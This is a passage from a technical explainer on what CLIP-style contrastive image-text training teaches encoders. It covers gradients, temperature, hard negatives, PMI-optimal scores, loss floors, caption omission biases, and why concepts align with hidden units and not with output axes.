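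Here $b_m(I_i)$ is the input's activation on image $i$, and $s_k(I_i)$ is the slope of unit $k$'s activation function for that image. An input that is high on dogs and low on cats, perhaps one for a certain muzzle shape, gets mostly positive terms, so its connection grows. For an input that is equally active on both, the terms tend to cancel. Backpropagation repeats this calculation through the lower layers, so training strengthens hidden units that help separate images with different captions.

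A unit that separates images with the same caption gets no such support. If two photographs in a batch share a caption vector, the difference $\mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j$ is zero. The text-to-image half of the loss pushes the two images toward equal similarity with that caption, because it counts each image as a mismatch for the other's copy of the caption.

This account holds only locally. In earlier layers, a unit's effect on the embedding depends on what else is active, so the same unit can help on one image and hurt on another. Because images share weights, a step for one dog picture also shifts the embeddings of other pictures. The calculation also works for any weighted combination of units, so it doesn't explain why a concept would end up in a single unit.

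### Which distinctions the negatives train

Without the subtracted average, every image and caption could move to the same point. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026) cites Ren and Li's analysis of a linear model, in which negatives also help keep the embeddings from collapsing into a few dimensions. The negatives therefore determine much of what the model learns, and the temperature controls how much each one counts.

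Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, analyzed the loss for models trained on images alone, where the formula for one half is the same. The pull on the right answer's similarity exactly equals the total push on the wrong ones, and a wrong answer's share grows exponentially with its similarity divided by $\tau$. For the dog on grass, with the similarities held fixed, changing the temperature gives these results:

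| Temperature | Push along dog − cat | Push along grass − sand | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| 0.07 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.0045 | 148 |

CLIP's temperature ends up at its lower limit of 0.01, so by late training almost all of the push away from wrong captions can come from the nearest ones. Their share also depends on how spread out the similarities are. *Towards Better Understanding of Contrastive Sentence Representation Learning* (2024) found that the nearest non-matching sentences dominated at a temperature of 0.05 in a fine-tuned sentence encoder. The original BERT model needed a much lower temperature for the same effect because its embeddings were closer together.

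When Wang and Liu counted only the single nearest negative, their model learned nothing useful. When they weighted all negatives equally, it learned much worse features than with the ordinary loss, but performance recovered when they restricted the equal weights to the nearest negatives. Concentrating on hard negatives is therefore an important part of why the loss works.

The hardest negative may be another caption that fits the image, such as "a puppy on a lawn" for the picture of a dog on grass. The gradient then includes "grass minus lawn", a distinction hardly visible in the picture. Wang and Liu describe the same dilemma for images, where a low temperature spreads the embeddings out well but also pushes apart pictures of the same kind of thing.

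Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, show the tradeoff in CLIP itself. They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, with either a learnable temperature that started at 0.01 or one that rose to 0.70.

| Measure after fine-tuning | Temperature near 0.01 | Temperature raised to 0.70 |
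|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of 80 object categories from images (mean average precision) | 18% | 70% |
| Right caption ranked first | 76% | 50% |
| ImageNet accuracy without further training | 52% | 16% |

At the high temperature, broad object categories were easy to read off but finer matching was worse, as the gradient weights would suggest. The 18% probably overstates the loss of category information, because Mager and colleagues trained the readout alongside the model. Low temperatures pack the classes into a narrow range, which may have made the classes slow to learn.

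Engineers can also directly change how much each negative counts in the loss. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) gives each pair its own temperature, so that negatives likely to come from the same domain as the example count more. Differences between domains then do less to lower the loss, so the model has to rely on other differences.

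### Why broad topics come first

A randomly initialized encoder places its embeddings in a narrow cone, so in an untrained model all similarities are nearly equal. Each of the 32,768 captions therefore has about the same probability, and the image-to-text push is roughly the image's own caption vector minus the average caption vector in the batch. Most of the other captions in a random batch describe something unrelated to the image, so a feature that separates animals from vehicles and documents helps distinguish the correct caption from thousands of others, compared with a handful at most for a feature that separates beagles from basset hounds.

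As the topics separate, unrelated captions lose probability and the remaining weight shifts to captions on the same topic. A larger batch is more likely to contain such captions. If one caption in 100,000 mentions giraffes, a giraffe picture in a batch of 32,768 has about a 28% chance of being compared with another giraffe caption. In a batch of 256, the chance is about 0.25%, so the smaller batch would rarely train the model to tell one giraffe picture from another.

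*NeuCLIP* (2025) makes a related point about the overall gradient. When computed from one batch, it is a biased estimate of the gradient over the full dataset. In controlled numerical experiments in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), the gradient approached a large-batch reference as the number of negatives grew, and a moderate number could be enough for a good approximation. These results are compatible, since a gradient can be accurate overall even when the batch lacks the rare comparisons that train fine distinctions.

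The order from broad to fine has some theoretical support. *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues, 2023) studies encoders that are single matrices. The cross-covariance between images and captions is a table of how strongly each image feature varies with each caption feature. A singular value decomposition breaks such a table into pairs of one image direction and one caption direction, ordered from strongest to weakest. With suitable regularization, each gradient step moves these encoders toward the leading pairs of a weighted version of the table.

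*CovMatch* (2025) found that the cross-covariance for Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs, is low-rank, so a few pairs of image and text directions account for most of it. Neither result shows that the leading directions are topics. That remains an inference from how random batches work.

"Broad" here describes the captions, and the image features that match them need not be abstract. *On the dynamic evolution of CLIP texture-shape bias* (2025) found that CLIP relies heavily on texture in the early epochs and more on shape later. At first, a green, finely textured patch may be enough to match captions about grass. Concepts in some form still appear early, since *Sparse CLIP* reports features shared by images and text after 1% of training, though some of these later change completely.

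### A target that moves

The text encoder that produces the caption vectors is also being trained. By symmetry, each caption vector moves toward its own image's vector and away from a weighted average of the other images' vectors. The text encoder starts out random, so "dog minus cat" is initially an arbitrary direction. The text encoder might therefore do all the adapting, in which case captions wouldn't guide the image features at all.

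Nguyen and colleagues analyze that case by holding the image embeddings fixed and training only the text embeddings. The vector for "dog" then aligns with the average embedding of the images captioned "dog", measured from the center of all the image embeddings, so the text embeddings take on the arrangement of the image embeddings.

In real training, the image embeddings change too. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the concept hierarchy in the image embeddings of a randomly initialized ViT-L/14, an average of 28% of the concepts from other branches lay too close to a given concept. In OpenAI's trained model, the average was 3%. An analysis that holds the image embeddings fixed can't explain that drop, although the drop alone doesn't show that words caused it.

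Nakada and colleagues offer a better answer because both encoders learn in their analysis. For a simplified linear loss, the cross-covariance depends only on the data, so the two encoders move toward a fixed target. For CLIP's loss, the current encoders determine the weight of each pair, but the cross-covariance is still computed from the original images and captions. The data determine which visual features go with which words, but not where "dog" lies in the shared space, because rotating all image and text embeddings together leaves every similarity unchanged.

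The wording of captions also limits which visual differences the image encoder can learn from them. Two photographs with identical captions have the same target, whatever the text encoder has learned. A word also has little systematic effect unless something visible varies with it. If captions mention Mondays but Monday pictures look like any others, the gradient has no stable visual feature to strengthen.

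*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) shows how caption details beyond the class label can help a model learn an object's own features. In the paper's linear model, nearly all cows stand on grass, and the cows vary much more than the grass does. A classifier trained only on the label "cow" learns to rely on the grass. Contrastive training also compares cow pictures with each other, so captions that describe how the cows differ make the model learn the cows' own features. This advantage disappears if the captions contain only the class label.

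However, a caption can create a target without naming a concept. "IMG_2041" gives its picture a target of its own, which a large enough encoder could learn to match from some accidental detail. Nakada and colleagues prove, again for linear encoders, that training can recover the features shared by images and texts even when many pairs are wrong, as long as a non-negligible fraction is right. The word "dog" appears repeatedly with pictures of dogs, while random mismatches tend to average out over many examples.

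## What visual information a low loss keeps and what it discards

How often images and captions occur together determines where the pushes on an image's embedding cancel out. The best possible similarity scores and the lowest possible loss therefore depend on the data alone, not on the network, and they determine what an image embedding has to contain.

### The best score and the lowest loss

In the image-to-text half of the loss, the model has to pick the right caption for an image $I$ from the $N$ in the batch. The right one came with the image, so it is a draw from $p(T\mid I)$, the distribution of captions for that image. The other $N-1$ came with other images, so they are draws from $p(T)$, the distribution of captions overall. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption $j$ is the right one equals

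$$\frac{p(T_j\mid I)/p(T_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}p(T_k\mid I)/p(T_k)}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the right answer, so no model can have a lower average loss than one whose probabilities match these. CLIP's probabilities have the same form, with $\exp s(I,T)$ in place of $p(T\mid I)/p(T)$, where $s(I,T)=\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}/\tau$ is the similarity divided by the temperature. They match when $\exp s(I,T)$ equals the ratio times some factor. In this half of the loss, the factor can vary from image to image, because it cancels in the fraction. In the text-to-image half, where the ratio is the same, it can vary only from caption to caption. Both conditions hold only if the factor is the same for every pair, so the best score is

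$$s^*(I,T)=\log\frac{p(I,T)}{p(I)\,p(T)}+\text{constant}.$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of image and caption. Uesaka and colleagues state the result for very large batches, but the argument above works for any batch size. The score measures co-occurrence, which can differ from description. If photographs of a certain beach often come with the caption "day three", the two should score high, although the caption describes nothing in the picture.

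The lowest loss follows from these scores. The ratio $p(T\mid I)/p(T)$ averages exactly 1 over randomly drawn captions, so in a large enough batch the denominator is close to $N$, and the loss on a pair is about $\ln N-\mathrm{PMI}(I,T)$. The average over all pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\min}\approx \ln N-\mathrm{MI}(I;T).$$

The mutual information $\mathrm{MI}(I;T)$ is the average PMI of real pairs. It measures how much an image reduces the uncertainty about its caption, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The term $\ln N$ is the loss from random guessing. *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives the same relation as a lower bound on the loss, $\ln N - \mathrm{MI}(I;T)$. The loss also can't be negative, so a batch of 32,768 can show at most 10.4 nats of mutual information.

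If an encoder reduces the image to an embedding $Z$, the lowest loss it can reach is $\ln N-\mathrm{MI}(Z;T)$. This is higher than the minimum for the full image by $\mathrm{MI}(I;T)-\mathrm{MI}(Z;T)$, the information about the caption that the encoder discarded. Keeping a visual detail lowers the minimum loss exactly as much as the detail helps predict the caption, given everything else in the embedding. This makes the second step of the four-step argument precise. The same derivation would hold if each image were paired with a sound recording instead of a caption.

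### Sufficient and minimal encoders

Tian and colleagues call an encoder $f$ *sufficient* if it loses nothing that the matching task needs:

$$\mathrm{MI}(f(I);T)=\mathrm{MI}(I;T).$$

A sufficient encoder $f$ is *minimal* if no other sufficient encoder keeps less information about the image, meaning that $\mathrm{MI}(f(I);I)\le \mathrm{MI}(f'(I);I)$ for every sufficient $f'$.

An encoder must be sufficient to reach the lowest loss, but it doesn't have to be minimal. An encoder that records everything in the captions and also the exact arrangement of pebbles in a corner of the image can have the same loss as one that ignores the pebbles. In *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, a survey of information theory in multimodal learning, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) also conclude that maximizing mutual information doesn't guarantee the removal of detail specific to one modality. They describe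 a method that adds a penalty on such detail to CLIP's loss and consistently improves on plain CLIP. This suggests that plain CLIP keeps some of that detail.

CLIP's use of dot products limits how much extra detail an embedding can keep. If the caption vectors span the embedding space, an image's scores with all captions determine its embedding. At the exact optimum, those scores are PMI values plus a constant, so two images with the same probability of each caption must have the same embedding. Extra detail could survive only in directions orthogonal to every caption vector. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, though, and a tiny shift in the embedding that tracks the pebbles would barely change the loss.

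Even when both sides of a pair are images, the information they share can strongly affect the features an encoder learns. Tian and colleagues trained encoders to match pairs of 64-by-64-pixel patches from the same photograph and varied the distance between the patches. As the patches moved apart, their estimated mutual information fell. The accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the resulting features first rose and then fell, peaking at an offset of 128 pixels. Tian and colleagues explain that the features keep irrelevant detail when the patches share too much and lose what the classifier needs when they share too little. In CLIP, the caption takes the place of the second patch, so the caption writer's choices determine what information the pair shares.

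### A world with two shapes and two colors

A small example shows how much encoding each attribute lowers the loss. Suppose every image contains a circle or a square, in red or blue, and all four combinations are equally common. Every caption names the shape, and half also name the color, equally often for red and blue. Captions drawn at random from the whole collection then replace 10% of the originals, to imitate web text unrelated to its image.

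For an image of a red circle, the probabilities are as follows:

| Caption | Probability for this image | Probability overall | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a circle" | 47.5% | 25% | 0.64 |
| "a red circle" | 46.25% | 12.5% | 1.31 |
| "a square" | 2.5% | 25% | −2.30 |
| "a blue circle" | 1.25% | 12.5% | −2.30 |
| "a red square" | 1.25% | 12.5% | −2.30 |
| "a blue square" | 1.25% | 12.5% | −2.30 |

The fully matching caption scores higher than "a circle" because it is rarer overall, so seeing it with this image is stronger evidence that they belong together. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the gap of 3.61 between the highest and lowest PMI corresponds to a difference in cosine similarity of only 0.036.

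When only the shape is right, "a blue circle" is as bad a match as "a blue square", because in this world a caption with one wrong word can only be a random replacement. If each caption vector were the sum of a shape vector and a color vector, at least one half-right caption would have to score between the full match and the complete mismatch. Purely additive caption vectors therefore can't reach the exact optimum, although this problem disappears when there are no random captions and the scores of all mismatches can fall without limit.

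Averaging the PMI over real pairs gives the mutual information: $0.475\times0.64+0.4625\times1.31-0.0625\times2.30\approx0.77$. An encoder that keeps only the shape can't tell a red circle from a blue one. For a circle, 95% of captions name the right shape, compared with 50% overall, so the mutual information falls to $0.95\ln1.9+0.05\ln0.1\approx0.49$. Without the $\ln N$ term, the loss floors are:

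| What the image embedding keeps | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Color only | −0.25 |
| Shape only | −0.49 |
| Shape and color | −0.77 |
| Shape, color and an unrelated texture | −0.77 |

Keeping color information lowers the minimum achievable loss by 0.27 nats, even though half of the captions omit color and some get it wrong. Keeping the texture doesn't change that minimum, because no caption depends on it.

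Without random captions, there is a simple formula for what an attribute earns. A caption that names attribute $A$ removes all uncertainty about it, which amounts to its entropy $H(A)$, and a caption that omits it removes none. If a share $q$ of captions name the attribute, and it is independent of everything else in the embedding, then encoding it lowers the floor by

$$q\times H(A).$$

Two equally common colors have an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If half of the captions name the color, encoding it reduces the loss by 0.35 nats. If 1% of captions name it, the reduction is 0.007 nats. For an attribute with 1,000 equally common values, such as which of 1,000 landmarks the picture shows, the reduction is ten times as large when 1% of captions name it, because each mention rules out more possibilities.

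The formula needs two qualifications. First, encoding an attribute lowers the loss less if the attribute is correlated with something already in the embedding. If nearly all cows stand on grass, an embedding that encodes "cow" gains little from also encoding "grass". Second, people don't choose at random which attributes to mention. Suppose 1% of bananas are blue and captions mention a banana's color only when it is blue. A caption without a color then implies a yellow banana, so every caption about a banana reveals its color. Encoding the color lowers the loss by its full entropy, 0.056 nats per banana picture, which is about a hundred times what the formula gives for a 1% mention rate.

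Even a small gain can matter, since 1% of the examples over CLIP's training is 128 million. The loss floor shows that an attribute is worth encoding, but not whether a network of limited size will learn to encode it before training ends.

### Too few dimensions for every pair

So far, each pair's similarity could take any value, but CLIP's embeddings have only 512 to 1,024 dimensions, which limits the combinations of similarities they can produce. The PMI values form a table with one row per image and one column per caption. Uesaka and colleagues point out that dot products of $d$-dimensional vectors, plus a constant, can only produce tables of rank $d+1$ or less. The toy world's table has four distinct rows, so its rank is at most four. A table for hundreds of millions of web captions could have a far higher rank, in which case CLIP can only approximate it and has to blur some distinctions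 that captions make.

Uesaka and colleagues tested how much the rank limit matters by representing each image and caption as a weighted set of points, which allows a richer similarity measure than a dot product. They trained small models on 3 million and 12 million captioned images and tested linear classifiers on 13 datasets. Average accuracy rose from 67.0% to 69.0% with the smaller collection and from 77.9% to 79.1% with the larger one. Some of that gain may come from the redesigned encoder, since the new model reached 67.4% on the smaller collection even with ordinary dot products. The rank limit therefore doesn't seem to lower accuracy much on these benchmarks, though most of them have at most a few hundred categories and wouldn't reveal the loss of fine distinctions.

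### Factors that image and caption always share

The toy calculation works because it specifies every probability. For realistic images, theorists instead assume that hidden factors generate each image and its caption, then prove which factors an encoder can recover. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) divides these factors into three groups. *Content* always has the same value in the image and the caption. *Style* affects both, but its value sometimes differs between them. *Modality-specific* factors affect only one, such as camera noise in the image or phrasing in the text.

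Their theorem concerns an idealized loss, with $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ now standing for embeddings inside a cube instead of on a sphere:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\|_2-\tfrac12\big(H(\mathbf{x})+H(\mathbf{y})\big).$$

The first term is zero when every image has the same embedding as its caption, and the second is lower when embeddings spread more evenly over the cube. To reach the minimum, an encoder must minimize both. If captions never mention an object's rotation, an image embedding that changed with rotation couldn't always match the caption's. The embedding can't depend on style either, because the caption's style value sometimes differs from the image's. It can therefore depend only on content. If it has as many dimensions as there are content factors, it must depend on every one of those factors to fill the cube evenly.

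Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that the embedding is $\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{c})$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is the list of content factors and $\mathbf{h}$ is some invertible function. They call this *block-identifiability*, meaning that the encoder recovers the content factors as a group and excludes all other factors, but doesn't necessarily separate the content factors from one another. Suppose the content is an object's horizontal and vertical position. An embedding whose two coordinates track the sum and difference of the positions, suitably rescaled, is as good as one with a coordinate for each position. Showing that the encoder learns a separate feature for each concept would require a further argument.

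The proof assumes continuous factors, which doesn't fit words very well, and smooth, reversible processes that turn the factors into images and captions. In a simulation that met these assumptions, Daunhawer and colleagues trained encoders with the ordinary contrastive loss and then tried to predict each kind of factor from the embeddings. Each style factor had a 75% chance of getting random noise on one side. The table gives the share of variance that the predictions explained ($R^2$):

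| Relations between factors | Content | Style | Modality-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correlated within each group | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Style depends on content | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

When style depends on content, an embedding that contains only content can still be used to predict style well. Correlations among content factors make the content easier to compress, which leaves room in the embedding for style itself.

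### What happens with spare dimensions

Nobody knows how many content factors web captions have, so CLIP's designers couldn't have matched the embedding size to that number. In *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, Gui, Ma and Ma (2025) found that contrastive training can produce embeddings of the right dimension without anyone setting it in advance. In their simplest experiment, each "image" and each "caption" was a list of 20 random numbers, and the two lists had two numbers in common. The encoders had three output dimensions, but the embeddings they learned occupied only a two-dimensional surface. Matching pairs had similarities close to 1, and the learned temperature fell toward zero.

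Mutual information alone can't explain this result, because it is infinite whenever two continuous embeddings agree exactly, whether they cover a surface or only a curve. Gui and colleagues therefore compare embeddings after rounding them to finer and finer grids, where mutual information stays finite. By that measure, a curve captures less of the two shared numbers than a surface does. A third dimension would have to depend on information found in only the image or only the text, so the embeddings would no longer agree. Gui and colleagues prove that the embeddings that minimize the loss have exactly the intrinsic dimension of the shared content, and that lowering the temperature always lowers the loss of these embeddings. The second result is consistent with CLIP's temperature falling to its lower limit.

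The proof requires that image and caption embeddings can match exactly while keeping all the shared information. The toy world doesn't meet this requirement, because any image can be paired with any caption, so only constant embeddings would always match. Web data presumably doesn't meet it either.

Daunhawer and colleagues tested a less tidy case with *Multimodal3DIdent*, a set of computer-generated scenes with captions. Each image shows one of seven objects, such as a cow or a teapot. The caption always gives the right shape and a rough position, such as "bottom-right", so shape and rough position are content. The object's color is style, because the same hue can have different names. The hue varies continuously in the image, and the caption uses the nearest color name from one of three lists, chosen at random. The object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background color affect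 only the image, and the choice among five types of phrasing affects only the text.

The embeddings encoded shape and position well unless they had fewer than three or four dimensions. With more dimensions, they also encoded the object's color, partly because color depended on position in these scenes and partly because the embeddings had spare dimensions. Rotation, spotlight and background were mostly missing at every embedding size. These image encoders therefore discarded most of what captions never mention, although a low loss doesn't require that. The text encoders discarded less. Phrasing could be recovered from their embeddings with 48% to 80% accuracy, compared with about 20% for guessing. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

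The behavior of color reconciles the theorem with the toy calculation. A continuous factor that image and caption share exactly carries unlimited mutual information, so it takes priority when dimensions are scarce. A factor that they share only some of the time carries less, but encoding it still lowers the loss if the embedding has room. Daunhawer and colleagues also conclude that, without tight limits on its size, an embedding can encode any factor the image and caption share, even if they share it only some of the time. CLIP's embedding has hundreds of dimensions, but it also has far more to encode than a shape and a position, so it isn't obvious whether its size is a tight limit.

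### Captions that omit things or get them wrong

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) applies this kind of theory to faulty captions. It distinguishes *selection bias*, where captions never express certain factors, from *perturbation bias*, where captions express a factor but sometimes give it the wrong value. In the paper's example, a picture of a large black cat has the caption "A cat that is red color", which omits the size and gets the color wrong.

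Their theorem uses the same idealized loss as Daunhawer and colleagues. When that loss is at its minimum, the embeddings depend only on the factors that captions always express and never alter. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because a billion captions that never mention size are no more informative about size than a million. The excluded factors can still be predicted from the embeddings if they correlate with the remaining ones.

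The 2026 revision also weakens the notion of recovery. Earlier proofs concluded that a single invertible function connects the content to the embedding. Cai and colleagues give a counterexample with two content factors between 0 and 1, in which the encoder treats the second factor as an angle and winds it around a circle several times. After rescaling, the embeddings fill their square evenly and images agree with their captions, so the idealized loss is at its minimum even though several different values of the second factor share one embedding. The revised theorem gives only a local guarantee that small changes in the content almost always change the embedding, so two quite different scenes may still have the same embedding. *Aligned, yet distinct* (Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2026) extends block-identifiability to more than two modalities but still defines it with a globally invertible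 function.

The idealized loss also differs from the real one. It contains entropies, whereas the real contrastive loss, in the limit of large batches, contains averages over a similarity function of fixed width. Cai and colleagues note that the two losses needn't have the same minimum. The theorems therefore suggest what CLIP's training should do but don't prove that it does so, and experiments with the real loss are still needed.

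One such experiment used MPI3D-Complex, a collection of 460,800 small photographs of objects that covers every combination of seven independent factors. Cai and colleagues treated horizontal and vertical position as image-specific and generated captions from the other five factors: the object's color, shape and size, the camera height and the background color. In one series of runs, the captions mentioned only color, then color and shape, and so on up to all five. In another, the captions mentioned all five, but the researchers replaced the values of one to four factors with random ones 90% of the time. After training, they tried to predict every factor from the image embeddings. They could generally predict the factors that the captions named reliably, but did poorly on those that were omitted or randomized.

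The result for omitted factors is good evidence that what captions mention determines what the final embedding contains, at least for simple scenes, because only the captions changed while the pictures and the training method stayed the same. When captions named only color, giving the embedding up to four dimensions didn't make the omitted factors noticeably easier to predict.

The scrambled captions are a weaker test of the theorem. With 90% of the values replaced at random, a caption gives the correct one of two sizes 55% of the time, so it carries only about 0.005 nats of information about size. It carries at most about 0.014 nats about any other factor. Almost any theory would predict that a network ignores such a weak signal. Even the PMI calculation predicts this, although it favors encoding a factor that captions only occasionally get wrong. A simulation by Cai and colleagues is more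 informative because its captions still carried a real signal about the faulty factors. The caption's copy of a faulty factor was exact a quarter of the time and noisy otherwise. When the factors were independent, the embeddings still explained at most 1% of the variance of the faulty ones, as the theorem predicts. But the researchers had set the number of dimensions to match the number of reliable factors, which left none to spare for the faulty ones.

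Cai and colleagues also assume that captions either always omit a factor or never do. They leave random omissions, the usual case on the web, to future work. The formula $q\times H(A)$ is the better guide for those. All of these results concern the final embedding, and hidden layers can retain information that the embedding has lost.

### How often web captions name things

To connect the theory to real data, Cai and colleagues counted how often captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web image-text pairs, mention each of 146 visual concepts or their synonyms. They sorted the concepts into 15 groups and averaged the rates within each group:

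| Group | Examples | Average share of captions that mention a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Color | red, blue | 2.16% |
| Object | chair, bottle | 1.63% |
| Post-processing | sepia, tilt-shift | 0.0118% |
| Stereotypes | "gangster look", "privileged" | 0.0003% |

These differences affect how much encoding a concept lowers the loss. Suppose a tenth of all images show something red, and 2.16% of all captions correctly mention it. Encoding "red" then lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats. If one image in a hundred has a sepia tone and 0.0118% of all captions correctly mention it, encoding "sepia" lowers the loss by about 0.0005 nats, a hundredth as much. The shares of red and sepia images are guesses, and not knowing the true shares limits what the caption counts can show. A concept may be rarely mentioned because captions usually omit it or because few images contain it. Only the first is selection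 bias, and telling the two apart would require knowing what the images show.

Cai and colleagues then tested two models trained on the same collection, both from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP. They gathered up to 200 Flickr photographs per concept and had the models choose among the concept names in each group. Both models did better on groups that captions mention often, such as animals and objects, than on rarely mentioned ones such as emotions and character traits.

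Cai and colleagues call this comparison descriptive, because it doesn't separate the effect of captions from other differences between the groups. An elephant is easier to recognize than a "deserving" person, regardless of captions. The trait and stereotype groups also had fewer than 30 photographs per concept, found by searching for labels that people would often disagree on. A group such as post-processing would allow a fairer test, since sepia is easy to see and to add to a photograph. One could train two models on the same images, add the word "sepia" to the relevant captions for only one of them, and compare how well their embeddings separate sepia photographs from the rest.

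## From caption content to directions and single units

A low loss constrains both how much caption content the embedding keeps and how it arranges that content. CLIP compares an image with a caption only through a dot product, so anything it uses to match captions must be readable as a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates.

### Reading a class off the embedding

To decide whether an image shows a dog or a cat, choose a set of captions $A_c$ for each class $c$, such as captions about dogs and captions about cats. Uesaka and colleagues build a linear classifier from these sets:

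$$h_c(I)=\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_c,\qquad \mathbf{w}_c=\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{y}\mid T\in A_c\big],\qquad b_c=\ln P(A_c).$$

The weights are the average caption vector of the class divided by the temperature, and the bias is the logarithm of how common those captions are. Now suppose that the scores have reached their optimum, the PMI plus a constant. Averaging the PMI over the captions in $A_c$ gives

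$$h_c(I)=\ln P(A_c\mid I)-D_c(I)+\text{constant}.$$

Here $D_c(I)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the general distribution of captions within class $c$ and their distribution for image $I$. For the dog class, it compares how people word dog captions in general with how they word them for this image. If the image has no effect on the wording within each class, $D_c(I)$ is zero. The softmax of the scores then gives the exact probability that the image's caption belongs to each class, and computing it needs only one direction per class.

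The theorem of Uesaka and colleagues bounds how much worse the best linear classifier can be than the best classifier of any kind, measured by cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{excess loss}\;\le\;\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+2\Delta.$$

- $\varepsilon_1$ limits the mismatch between the true label probabilities and the caption probabilities $P(A_c\mid I)$, normalized over the classes.
- $\varepsilon_2$ limits $D_c(I)$, the effect of the image on wording within a class.
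- $\Delta$ is the largest error in the model's score for any image-caption pair, compared with the optimum.

The earlier world of two shapes and two colors shows why the wording of the captions matters. For an image of a red circle, 95% of captions name a circle. A classifier that averages over all captions about circles and all captions about squares gives "circle" a probability of only 91.5%, because the circle average includes "a blue circle", which fits the image badly. A classifier that uses only "a circle" and "a square" gives exactly 95%. This helps explain why CLIP users classify images with plain templates such as "a photo of a dog" and average over several of them. Uesaka and colleagues argue that such templates roughly satisfy the first two conditions, because they contain little that is specific to any one image.

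The third condition is much harder to satisfy. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, an error of 0.005 in one cosine similarity makes $\Delta$ equal to 0.5, which loosens the bound by 1 nat, more than the 0.69-nat loss from guessing between two equally likely classes. The theorem is therefore more useful as an explanation of why linear readout works than as a guarantee for a trained model.

It also applies to any disjoint sets of captions, whether or not they correspond to a concept. For example, captions with an even number of letters have an average vector, but images would hardly help predict which captions those are. Nameable concepts get useful directions because captions mention them and those mentions can be predicted from the images.

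### Why the output coordinates are arbitrary

Having a direction for "dog" doesn't mean having a unit for it. Multiply every image embedding and every text embedding by the same rotation matrix $R$. Because $R^\top R$ is the identity,

$$(R\mathbf{x})\cdot(R\mathbf{y})=\mathbf{x}^\top R^\top R\,\mathbf{y}=\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}.$$

Rotating the image and text embeddings by the same matrix $R$ leaves every similarity unchanged, so the loss on every possible batch also stays the same. In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that if an unconstrained objective depends only on pairwise similarities, rotating an optimal solution gives another optimal solution. Each CLIP encoder ends in a matrix multiplication, so multiplying both final matrices by $R$ produces an ordinary CLIP model that computes the same similarities.

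Suppose one of a model's 512 output coordinates responded only to dogs. Applying the same random rotation to the image and text embeddings would spread that response over all 512 coordinates, with a typical weight of about 0.04 on each. The model would recognize dogs as well as before, but it would no longer have a "dog" unit. The contrastive loss would be unchanged, so it can't explain why any coordinate of the final embedding would stand for a concept.

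### What singles out axes inside a network

Hidden layers are different, as Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) showed with an ordinary classifier in *Network Dissection*, years before CLIP. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, and counted how many distinct concepts had a matching unit before and after. The rotated layer had 80% fewer, and with partial rotations the number fell steadily as the rotation grew. The rotation lost no information, since the next layer could undo it. The concepts were therefore aligned with the individual units more than with random directions in the same space.

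One likely cause is that networks apply nonlinear functions to each unit separately, so rotating the activations can change what a layer computes. ReLU, for example, replaces negative activations with zero, which turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt2,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, found that the only invertible linear transformations that can pass through ReLU without this problem are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number, neither of which mixes units. They then repeated the rotation test on three networks. The share of interpretable units fell under rotation in a standard ResNet-50, but not in a ResNet-50 without the activation function at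 the output of its residual blocks, or in a ConvNeXt, which also has none there. This is good evidence for the role of the nonlinearity, because the modified ResNet-50 differs from the standard one only in lacking that activation function.

However, a nonlinearity makes the axes matter without determining which concepts end up on them. Godfrey and colleagues also joined the early layers of one small network to the later layers of another, trained from a different starting point, and allowed only reordering and rescaling of units in between. Accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers, which suggests the two networks had similar units. But a full linear map did clearly better, so they weren't simply the same units in a different order.

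*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams et al., 2025) tested whether some axes are better for the task than others. The study trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The matching networks were more accurate at every layer tested, especially at deeper layers. But the alignment measure also depends on the overall geometry of the activations, so the avoiding networks may have done worse because they had to avoid a good geometry as well as good axes.

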